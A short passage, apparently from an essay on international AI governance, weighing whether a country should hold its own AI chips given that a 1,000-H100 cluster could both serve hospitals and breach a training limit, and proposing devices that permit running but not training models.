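It might also want chips within its borders, so it could keep using AI after a quarrel with the great powers. But the same chips would help it break the agreement. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could run AI for hospitals and ministries, but could also reach MIRI's training limit in about twelve days. The leaders could offer such a cluster much more safely if engineers developed reliable devices that let chips run existing models but not train new ones.
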